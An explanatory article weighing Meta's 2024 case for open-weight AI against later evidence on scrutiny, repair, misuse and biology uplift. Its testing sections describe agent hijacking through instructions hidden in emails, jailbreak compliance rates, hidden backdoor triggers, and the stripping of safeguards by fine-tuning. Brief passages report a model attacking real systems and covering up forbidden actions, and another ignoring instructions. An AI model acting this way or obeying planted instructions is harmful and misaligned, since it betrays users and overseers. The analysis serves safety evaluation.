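# Meta's 2024 case that open AI models are safer and help the West compete with China, and how it held up

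## What the July 2024 letter argued

On 23 July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, published an open letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" ("the 2024 letter"). Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike its main American competitors, it let anyone download its best models. Zuckerberg defended this practice by arguing that AI is safer when models are open to everyone, and that closing American models would handicap the United States without stopping China. By 2026 Chinese developers' open models led in use, and Meta was keeping its own strongest model closed.

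The letter came out during a fight over legislation. TIME reported the next day that two bills, SB 1047 in California and the ENFORCE Act in Congress, would limit what companies like Meta could release. It also reported that many of the investors and executives who praised the letter had spent recent weeks campaigning against such rules.

### Weights, and what downloading them allows

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the model predicts the next word in its training text well. A fairly short program then runs a user's text through the finished weights to produce a reply, so anyone who has the weights and such a program has the model. The largest model Meta released with the letter has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which is far too much for a laptop's memory but fits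 on an ordinary external drive.

With a closed model, the file stays on the developer's servers. Other people use the model through an app or through a paid interface (an API) that their own software sends requests to. The developer can watch what they do with it and cut off their access.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the consequences. People can run the model on their own machines without sending data to anybody, study it, train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) and pass on the resulting model, known as a derivative. They can also remove the safeguards, since a few rounds of further training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Release is irreversible. A hosting site can take down its copy, but other people's copies remain, and a developer who later finds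 a flaw can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone switch to it.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API without releasing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still counts such models as closed. Models such as BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, go further than open-weight models because their makers also published the training data and code.

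Zuckerberg called open-weight release "open source AI", and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, objected. Under that definition, the human-readable code is public and its licence lets anyone use it for any purpose. The Initiative had already complained about Llama 2, the previous generation, in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. As Fortune (2023) noted, the Llama 2 licence required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which shut out Meta's largest rivals. A separate policy banned certain uses. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a marked-up comparison by Mitchell (2024), shows that both restrictions carried over into the licence for the new models. The Initiative later wrote a definition for AI, which requires the full training code and enough information about the training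 data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta published no such code or data for Llama, so "open-weight" is the more accurate term.

### The release of Llama 3.1

Llama is Meta's family of language models, first released in February 2023 according to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025). Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) reported more than 300 million downloads of all Llama versions by the time of the letter. The new generation, Llama 3.1, came in three sizes, 8B, 70B and 405B, where B stands for billions of parameters.

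The model sizes suit different users. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the programmer Simon Willison expected the 8B model to run comfortably on consumer hardware, and he had previously run a 70B model on an Apple machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama Team ran the 405B model at 16-bit precision on 16 high-end graphics processors across two machines. Storing most of the model's numbers at lower precision let it run on a single server. Meta acknowledged that an average developer would find the 405B model hard to work with.

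It was the 405B model that gave the letter its occasion. Open models had mostly trailed closed ones until then, by Meta's own account. The Llama Team trained this one with 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost fifty times as many as the largest Llama 2, and published test results next to those of the leading closed models of the day:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
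|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

These are Meta's figures. Willison, reading them on the day, also put the model in the same class as the two closed ones.

The Llama 3 licence had forbidden people to use the model's outputs to improve other language models. Mitchell found that Meta had dropped this ban, a change that mattered beyond Meta's own customers. Developers could now openly use the 405B model for distillation, which means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. If they distributed the new model, they had to put "Llama" at the front of its name.

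### What Meta stood to gain

Zuckerberg's letter first addressed developers, then explained how Meta benefited from open models, and then turned to the rest of the world. He told developers that open models would give them control over their own models, privacy for their data, lower running costs and independence from any single supplier.

Zuckerberg was fairly frank about Meta's own interest in open AI. Meta's services reach people through phones that run Apple's software, and Apple decides what Meta may build there and takes a share of the revenue. Zuckerberg called that experience a "major reason" for wanting open AI (Shibu, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing …*). He did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed platform again. Meta would also benefit from any tools that outside developers built around Llama, much as it had saved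 billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs and letting suppliers standardise on them.

Meta also did not sell access to its models, so giving Llama away cost it little revenue. Doing the same would have badly damaged the business of a company like OpenAI, and Zuckerberg suggested that this was one reason closed developers lobbied governments against open release. He also expected competition to stay so close that releasing any one model would not give rivals a large advantage. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought this was a good point about the race at the time, but added that the race would eventually slow down. Zuckerberg's reasons were specific to Meta's position in 2024, and a year later he wrote that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

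### The five claims

In the letter's discussion of safety, Zuckerberg divided harms into unintentional and intentional. Unintentional harm is harm that nobody running the system meant to cause, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice or, in what Zuckerberg called more futuristic scenarios, a model copying itself or pursuing some goal to the detriment of humanity. He put most of people's worries about AI in this category, including most of the catastrophic ones. Intentional harm requires a bad actor, and he distinguished individuals and small groups from states with vast resources, above all China. His answers to these concerns come to five claims, restated here with their premises.

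1. The scrutiny claim: open models will cause less unintentional harm than closed ones. Outsiders can inspect and test a model that they can download, and with many people looking, somebody will find flaws that the developer missed. For the argument to go through, somebody must also repair what they find, a step Zuckerberg left unspoken. His evidence came from software, where he held that open source had historically been more secure for this very reason. He had opened the letter with the example of Unix, an operating system of which the big computer companies once each sold a closed version of their own. Linux, a free system along the same lines whose code anyone can read and change, attracted developers because it was cheap and easy to modify, and by his account it ended up more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix. It now runs much of cloud computing and underlies most mobile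 phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to go the same way, so the comparison served him both as evidence about security and as a commercial prediction. He added that Llama together with Meta's own safety tools, such as Llama Guard, a small model that screens requests and replies, would probably be safer than closed models.

2. The search-engine baseline: a model's danger is only the harm it makes possible beyond what a quick web search already allows. The premise is that models learn from information that is already on the internet. This is a rule for measuring danger and makes no forecast. Meta applied it before the release. In a test on chemical and biological weapons, the Llama Team had pairs of people spend six hours planning a fictitious attack, some with internet access only and some with Llama 3 as well, and experts who scored the plans found no significant difference. A test with 62 volunteers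 on hacking exercises came out the same way. Researchers on AI policy use a broader version of the idea, marginal risk, in which the comparison includes AI models already in circulation. Under that version every release raises the bar for the next, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up.

3. The balance-of-power claim: wide access is safer because large, well-resourced actors can check small bad ones. Zuckerberg granted that the baseline would not settle matters for ever, since individuals might one day use AI to devise entirely new harms out of public information. At that point, he argued, safety would depend on who was stronger. Governments and big institutions have more computing power than criminals do. Open release gives everyone models of a similar generation. And between two sides with similar models, the one with more computing power should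 win. He cited Meta's social networks, where the company's larger AI systems catch less sophisticated actors who use smaller ones.

4. The denial claim: closing American models would not keep them from China. China is good at espionage, a model is a file small enough to carry out of a building, and most technology companies, Zuckerberg wrote, are nowhere near the level of security that would make theft difficult. The likely result of closing everything would then be a world in which a few big companies and America's adversaries have the leading models, while startups, universities and small businesses go without.

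5. The leadership claim: restricting American work to closed development makes it likelier that the United States does not lead. Here the premise is that the country's advantage lies in decentralised and open innovation, which closing would take away. Zuckerberg wanted an open ecosystem instead, with the leading companies working closely with the American government and its allies so as to keep a lasting first-mover advantage. He did not define what it would be to lead. It could mean having the most capable models (a frontier lead) or having the models that most people download, adapt and run (an adoption lead), and a country can have one without the other.

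### Which claims depend on which

The other four claims do not depend on the scrutiny claim. But if outside examination found little, Zuckerberg's overall conclusion that open AI is safer would lose its support on the harms he considered most important.

Zuckerberg's argument about intentional harm by small actors has two stages. The search-engine baseline covers models too weak to help anyone more than a search would, and the balance-of-power claim covers stronger ones. A reader could accept the baseline but reject the balance-of-power claim, and so approve of releasing Llama 3.1 while opposing the release of some later model. A reader could also think that a model added real danger over a search engine but was still worth releasing if it helped defenders more than attackers. Passing the baseline test shows only that a model adds no danger, so Zuckerberg needed the scrutiny claim or the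 balance-of-power claim to argue that openness makes people safer.

Neither of those covers a hostile state, which may have as much computing power as the defenders, so the letter makes a separate argument about China. It claims that closing models would do little to deny them to China and would do much to damage American leadership. Either claim could be wrong while the other held. If closing would in fact have kept American models out of Chinese hands for a few years, it might still have lost the United States its lead, and a government would have to weigh the delay against that loss. If closing did no damage to the American lead but the models leaked anyway, it would be futile, and the case against it would depend on what startups and universities lost. The denial claim could also stop being true, because it rests on the poor security of AI companies in 2024, which they could improve.

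The balance-of-power claim is in tension with the strategy for maintaining American leadership. The first relies on everybody having models of a similar generation, so that large actors can check small ones, but the United States can have a first-mover advantage only if others are behind. The two are compatible if the American advantage comes from something other than exclusive possession of the models, and Zuckerberg attributed it to the strength of the ecosystem and to cooperation between companies and governments.

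The dispute over the term "open source" affects only the letter's claim about scrutiny. The other four claims require only that people can download the weights. The scrutiny claim relies on evidence from software whose source code anyone can read, but people who examine Llama have the weights without the training data.

### What the letter forecast

Zuckerberg also made three predictions that can be checked against later events. The most specific was about capability. He wrote that Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of models and that Llama 3 was competitive with the best. Starting in 2025, he wrote, "we expect future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry" (quoted in Digital Trends' *Meta unveils Llama 3.1, its biggest and best open source model yet*).

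He also expected Llama to become the industry standard, as Linux had. He gave no date for this, but he did state the condition that Llama be competitive, efficient and open "generation after generation", in words that Siegler quoted. That condition would fail if a generation fell behind or Meta kept one closed.

Zuckerberg's last forecast was that the Llama 3.1 release would be the turning point at which most developers began to use mainly open models, and that their share would only grow. He gave no figure for how many developers used such models in 2024, and he did not say whether he would count a developer who used an open model for routine work and paid for a closed one for harder tasks. Unlike the other two forecasts, this one could come true through any company's open models, including Chinese ones.

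## Does public scrutiny make open models safer?

The scrutiny claim has four steps: people can inspect an open model, they find its faults, somebody fixes them, and the model's users are safer as a result. All four can happen with open source software. In April 2014 security researchers announced a flaw, nicknamed Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. The faulty code had been public for two years, so openness had not guaranteed that anybody would notice it. But after the announcement, any programmer could see the mistake, a missing check on the length of a message. A few extra lines of code fixed it, and website operators could install the corrected version at once.

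Zuckerberg still relied on this comparison two years after the letter. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026 ("the 2026 essay"), he wrote that widely used open source systems had proved more secure because more people can find weaknesses, harden the systems and "easily upgrade to the latest most secure versions". Of these steps, upgrading is the one where AI models least resemble software.

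### What people can inspect

Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but training produced the 405 billion numbers in the largest Llama 3.1 model, and no single number holds a rule such as "never give out a password". To understand why the model behaves as it does, an outsider would also need the training data and code, which Meta withheld, as developers of open-weight models usually do.

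With the weights, outsiders can still run the model as often as they like, without the filters that a developer puts around its own app. They can also record the numbers the model computes as it runs. Interpretability researchers use these recordings to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its internal workings, which is the nearest equivalent to reading source code.

Working out how a model works is hard even for the company that trained it. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break its models down into understandable parts and describe how they fit together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, announced that the team had turned towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text were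 making better progress. Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, though the team does not yet trust them as a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, reported a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Both teams have access to the weights, the training data and the staff who did the training, while a volunteer who downloads an open model gets only the weights.

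Researchers can partly read a model's internal workings, and public weights do help with this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved version of the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The original tool averages these tables over many positions in a text to get one fixed translation from a layer's internal numbers to the concepts they represent. Some positions contribute mostly noise, so the new version sorts the internal states into groups, fits a translation for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In the researchers' tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. They published the code and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so anybody can check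 how well the tool works on that model, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude. But the tool only shows which concepts are active at a given moment, and that is still far from identifying all of a model's faults.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it. This written reasoning has been one of the more useful sources of evidence, but it may be becoming less so. Lindsey reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative for monitoring than an earlier model's.

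### What testers have found by running the models

Outsiders therefore learn most of what they know about open-weight models by giving them tasks and watching the results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has run one long series of such tests. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

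In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including some private ones it had built itself. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark.

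The results on agent hijacking are the most relevant to the claim about scrutiny. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by reading email and running programs. An attacker tries to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, so that it follows those instead of its user's. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on their users' login details. The attacker intends this harm but the person running the agent does not, so it fits Zuckerberg's definition of unintentional harm reasonably well.

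CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

These numbers compare developers and do not isolate the effect of openness, since gpt-oss is also an open-weight model. CAISI is also not a neutral party. Howard Lutnick, the secretary of its parent department, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But anyone who doubts the figures can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the public tests, which is an advantage of open weights.

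Three months later CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, comparing it with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the earlier DeepSeek models. Kimi solved 40.0% of the hacking exercises in a set called Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. On a set of real programming problems, it solved 56.2%, compared with 66.7% for Opus 4. CAISI also tested for censorship. When it asked its questions in Chinese, the answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic, so a tester who worked only in English would have missed most of the problem.

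CAISI has continued these evaluations. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The latest assessment of a Chinese model on NIST's list of updates, from September 2026, covers the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

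### The CrowdStrike test

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a narrower study by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether irrelevant political details change the quality of the computer code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 short descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution or an industrial control system based in Tibet. They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests to each model they tested. Another language model then scored the security of the resulting code from 1 to 5. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

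Without any such description, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was described as being for the industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, even though none of these details was relevant to the tasks.

With 250 answers per description, the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 expected from the baseline. It appears to be the largest effect among 121 descriptions, and the largest of many results is usually partly due to chance. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its exact size, because the effect recurred across related subjects and in a second model.

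CrowdStrike then asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working one with a sign-up form and a page for managing accounts, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so any visitor could open the management page and see users' data. The code had severe flaws every time the researchers repeated the request. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

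Because the weights were public, CrowdStrike could test the bare model, without any filters that DeepSeek might have put on its own app or paid service, so it knew that the fault lay in the weights. It could also read the model's reasoning. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes drawing up a detailed plan for the task before declining in a single sentence. Even with the weights, CrowdStrike could not establish why the code got worse. It thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. Its best guess was that training the model to follow the party's line had also taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this affected the code it wrote.

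The researchers also admitted that political triggers had been fairly easy to anticipate. Someone who wanted to hide a behaviour would choose a trigger that is hard to guess. They could add training examples in which a particular odd phrase leads to harmful behaviour, and the finished model would act normally until somebody used that phrase. Inspectors cannot yet find the phrase by examining the weights, and testers sending 30,250 requests would find it only if one of them contained the phrase or something close to it. NIST lists such backdoors among the things its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) should look for in foreign models.

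A fault can also get into training data without anyone planting it. DeepSeek had distilled R1 into several smaller models by training them on text that R1 wrote, and one of these started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama. CrowdStrike found nearly the same biases in that model, often in a more extreme form, so the fault had spread through R1's text. To identify which of R1's answers carried it, an outsider would need the training examples as well as both sets of weights.

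### Who repaired what

CrowdStrike published its findings in November 2025, ten months after R1's release, and did not mention a fix. Even if DeepSeek's later models write safer code for Tibetan customers, the copies of R1 that people downloaded in January 2025 have not changed. Correcting R1 would not correct the distilled Llama model either. Somebody would have to retrain that model separately, and then retrain anything others had made from it.

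There is some sign of progress on hijacking, though in another company's model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used a system that keeps generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 took more attempts to hijack than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. Z.ai had published no hijacking results of its own, and CAISI did not link the improvement to its earlier findings about DeepSeek. People who switched to GLM-5.2 got a more resistant agent, but R1-0528 remained as vulnerable as before for those who kept using it.

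Moonshot may not want to repair the censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking. CrowdStrike noted that Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Any programmer would have called the missing check in OpenSSL a mistake, but the developers best placed to fix a model's political answers may have made them that way on purpose.

Repaired weights also reach users less easily than repaired software does. A programmer who has modified an open source program can usually add a few corrected lines from someone else and keep their own changes. People who have fine-tuned a model have to take the new weights, repeat their own training and test the result again, and most will do so only if they hear about the problem.

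When someone finds a flaw in an open model, there is often no way to tell everyone who uses it. In a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described how businesses download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which keep the original's behaviour without disclosing where it came from. After asking American companies about their use of Chinese models for seven months, the committees concluded that much of this use was hard to track and that replacing a model could take months. They were making a case against Chinese developers, but derivatives of Llama spread in the same way.

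The timing makes this worse, because the public can inspect weights only after release, when the developer can no longer take them back. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks, its last chance to change every copy, to test and strengthen its safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. CAISI's assessment came out on 17 September, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who published their own tests for Anthropic twelve days later in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In late October the security firm Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). By then the weights had been public for two months. In *China's open AI models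 are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) likewise saw the popularity of these models as exposing the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

A permanent copy does have one advantage for safety. A hospital that has tested a downloaded model knows that the same model will be running next month. The developer of a closed model can change it overnight, and an update that fixes one fault may introduce another. So open weights help operators who test carefully and keep up with the research much more than those who install a model and forget about it.

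### Llama with Llama Guard

Zuckerberg also claimed that Llama would be safer than closed models once Llama Guard filtered its requests and replies. Closed developers run similar filters on their own servers, so the comparison is fair only if the closed model's filters are also on.

Before the release of Llama 3.1, Meta's Llama Team tested the 405B model with Llama Guard on its own collection of requests and found it at least as safe as two competing systems, which it did not name. This gives some support to Zuckerberg's claim, but the result came from the developer, and outsiders could not examine the requests. The team also acknowledged that filters block some harmless requests.

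CAISI's July 2026 assessment looked at a different situation. It tested the American closed models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 and the other open-weight models with no added filter, as people get them when they download the weights. Some of the advantage of the closed models may therefore come from their filters, and a tool like Llama Guard might have narrowed the gap. But CAISI's choice was a realistic one. A closed developer turns on its filter for every customer. With an open model, each operator has to install a filter, pay for the computing power and keep it up to date, and some will not bother. (Those who intend harm will leave it off, a problem that belongs with deliberate misuse.)

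A filter would also miss some of the faults described above. Llama Guard looks for harmful requests and harmful answers. The request for a Uyghur community's website was harmless, and the answer was an ordinary-looking program with a check missing.

Meta later built more of the protection into the weights. It gave Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model released in October 2026, additional safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations", according to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026). The announcement does not mention Llama Guard. It reports strong results on the risks Meta measured and promises a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the model before they could read the report.

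### How much examination closed models get

Supporters of open release can fairly reply to much of this that outsiders are even less able to examine a closed model. When a closed model refuses a request, they may not know whether the refusal came from the model or a filter, and if they repeat a test a month later, they may be testing a different model. Nobody could have run CrowdStrike's test on GPT-5's weights alone without OpenAI's help.

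Not having a model's weights can limit even government testers, as it did with Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested its hacking abilities in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a selection of tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. With GLM-5.2, CAISI had downloaded the weights and run everything on its own servers, which also kept its private test questions away from Z.ai.

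But developers of closed models can give selected examiners more access than they give the public. To measure the full abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, CAISI used versions with the outer filters switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. Companies can also hire specialist firms to test their models. Such testing can happen before release, while the developer can still change the model or withhold it.

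These arrangements depend on the developers' consent. NIST's centre, CAISI, works with them through voluntary agreements and concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so such an agreement would be unlikely to produce a study of whether a model writes worse code for Tibetans. Even CAISI reached the American models through cloud services, so it could test their behaviour but not study their weights. When a closed model does something alarming, the people who can look inside it mostly work for its developer, and the public learns only what the developer chooses to publish. Lindsey, for example, described Anthropic's team investigating cases in which Claude had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

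By 2026, Zuckerberg had shifted towards forms of examination that do not need public weights. In the 2026 essay, he proposed that leading developers give the government copies of new models still in training. He also argued that if billions of people were using and scrutinising personal AI agents, their developers would by then have solved the problem of making the agents serve their users. People can do this kind of scrutiny by using an agent through an app. They would quickly notice a rude or useless answer, but probably not a missing password check in a program they cannot read.

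The claim that public scrutiny finds faults in open models holds up fairly well. Because DeepSeek published its weights, outsiders could find faults that its customers would want to know about without the company's permission, and others can check their work. People choosing a model today can use those results to avoid a bad one. The evidence that scrutiny gets faults fixed is much weaker. None of these studies follows a fault from discovery to repair in the copies already in use, whereas the developer of a closed model can correct a fault for all its users on the same day, if it finds the fault and wants to fix it. It remains unproven whether open models cause less accidental harm than closed ones, and the history of Linux does not settle the question.

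## Do open models add to the danger of deliberate misuse?

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who downloads them, and a few of those people may want to hurt others. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg proposed a search-engine baseline, which counts only the harm a model makes possible beyond what a quick web search already allows. Meta had decent evidence in July 2024 that Llama 3.1 met this standard. By 2026, the best models, including open ones, did better than people with a web search on several tests of dangerous biology. Meta was by then defending an open release by comparing it with other companies' open models. Biology is a cleaner test of the baseline than hacking, because the abilities that help hackers also help defenders.

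### The comparison behind the baseline

Zuckerberg's rule is one version of a more general measure. Early in 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. This is the extra risk that society runs because of them, compared with closed models or older technology. For any one kind of attacker it is a subtraction:

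added harm = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

The second term covers everything else the attacker could use and the defences already in place. Kapoor's team reviewed existing research on several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and found it insufficient to show how much open models had added to the danger.

The answer depends heavily on what the second term includes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 small groups of amateurs each try to plan an attack, and that 100 of them would produce a workable plan if they had a certain new open model.

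| What the groups could use without the new model | Workable plans without it (invented) | Workable plans the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A web search | 20 | 80 |
| A closed model with safeguards | 30 | 70 |
| An existing open model | 90 | 10 |

An attacker will use the most helpful tool available, so the relevant row is the one for the best tool that already exists. If the only other AI models are closed ones that mostly refuse to help, releasing the new model adds 70 workable plans. If someone has already released an open model that is nearly as good, releasing the new one adds 10. Zuckerberg's rule gives 80 in both cases.

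Zuckerberg's rule, which compares a model with web search, is stricter than it looks. Models improve much faster than web search, so a developer who applied the rule consistently would eventually have a model that failed it, whatever competitors had released. The letter relied on its balance-of-power claim to cover that case. If the developer instead measured marginal risk against existing models, its models might never fail, because each release raises the baseline.

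### Whether the argument can justify every release

People have already downloaded strong Chinese open models, and an American company cannot undo that by withholding its own model. If its model is no better than those, releasing it gives attackers little they don't already have.

This doesn't mean every release is safe, because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a government allowed any open release that added no more than 15 workable plans in the invented example. Starting from 30, seven releases that each added 10 would bring the total to 100. The government would allow all seven, but it would block a single release that added 70.

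The developer of the most dangerous open model also can't use this argument, because nobody else has released an equally dangerous one. It might reply that a rival soon will. If so, its release still gives attackers the same abilities earlier, perhaps by six months, and the harm depends on what defenders would have done with that time. But the reply relies on a forecast about a competitor, which can make the same forecast about the developer.

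One solution is to measure the total increase in risk from a fixed starting point. Another is to consider what each developer has shown about its own model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the context, and rejects precedent as a basis for release. Under such a scheme, a developer could cite a rival's model as evidence about risk, but would still have to show that its own was safe enough.

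### What models add to a web search

Meta's own test of Llama 3.1 used internet access alone as its baseline and found that the model added no significant benefit. Participants, some with formal scientific training and some without, wrote plans that had to cover obtaining restricted materials, laboratory work and avoiding detection. The result held for both the 70B and 405B models, and for biological and chemical scenarios separately. The test could have missed a small effect, and it measured only written plans. Still, it made the right comparison for the claim in the letter, and few developers had published anything as direct.

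The premise behind the claim was already open to question. A week after the letter, the NTIA, the agency that advises the American president on telecommunications, published a report on open weights. The chapter on misuse, NTIA's *Public Safety*, distinguished language models, which spread widely available information, from biological design tools, which can create new information. These tools are specialised models for tasks such as designing DNA sequences. A web search is a poor baseline for them because they can produce designs that nobody has published.

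Language models also soon went beyond repeating published information. In April 2025 researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Virologists usually learn these skills from colleagues. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists, who could search the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities.

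A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than its earlier models had, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. In one Anthropic trial, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small and the margins of error wide, but Meta had made the same sort of comparison a year earlier and got the opposite result. OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent under its stricter biological safeguards in July 2025, also as a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several developers adding safeguards that year for this reason.

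Building a weapon takes more than good plans and correct answers, though. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with access to AI models and 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is the best evidence since 2024 for the letter's position. It suggests that models from mid-2025 helped much less with handling cells and equipment than with planning, although the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

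The most ambitious attacks also seem to remain out of reach. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to make a novel biological or chemical weapon. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed, based on the public evidence, but noted that the conclusion relied heavily on the judgement of a few experts. For now, the concern is mostly that models could help people make known agents that they could not have made before.

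### How close open models have come

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, gives one of the more detailed comparisons of open and closed models in biology. Muse Spark was Meta's new flagship, which people could use only through Meta's own apps. Four months later Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that it had distilled from Muse Spark to run on consumer hardware. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces the model card, the developer's summary of a model's abilities and risks, and includes results for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Together with the original results for o3 and the virologists, they give this picture:

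| Virology Capabilities Test | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists with internet access | – | 22.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, 2025) | open | 26.1% |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta, 2026) | open | 37.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, 2026) | open | 41.6% |
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | closed | 43.8% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | open | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, 2026) | closed | 49.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta, 2026) | closed | 49.7% |

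The figures come from different testers, so gaps of a point or two mean little. But an open model now scores about twice as high as virologists who could search the web, and roughly the same as a closed model whose developer considers it dangerous without safeguards.

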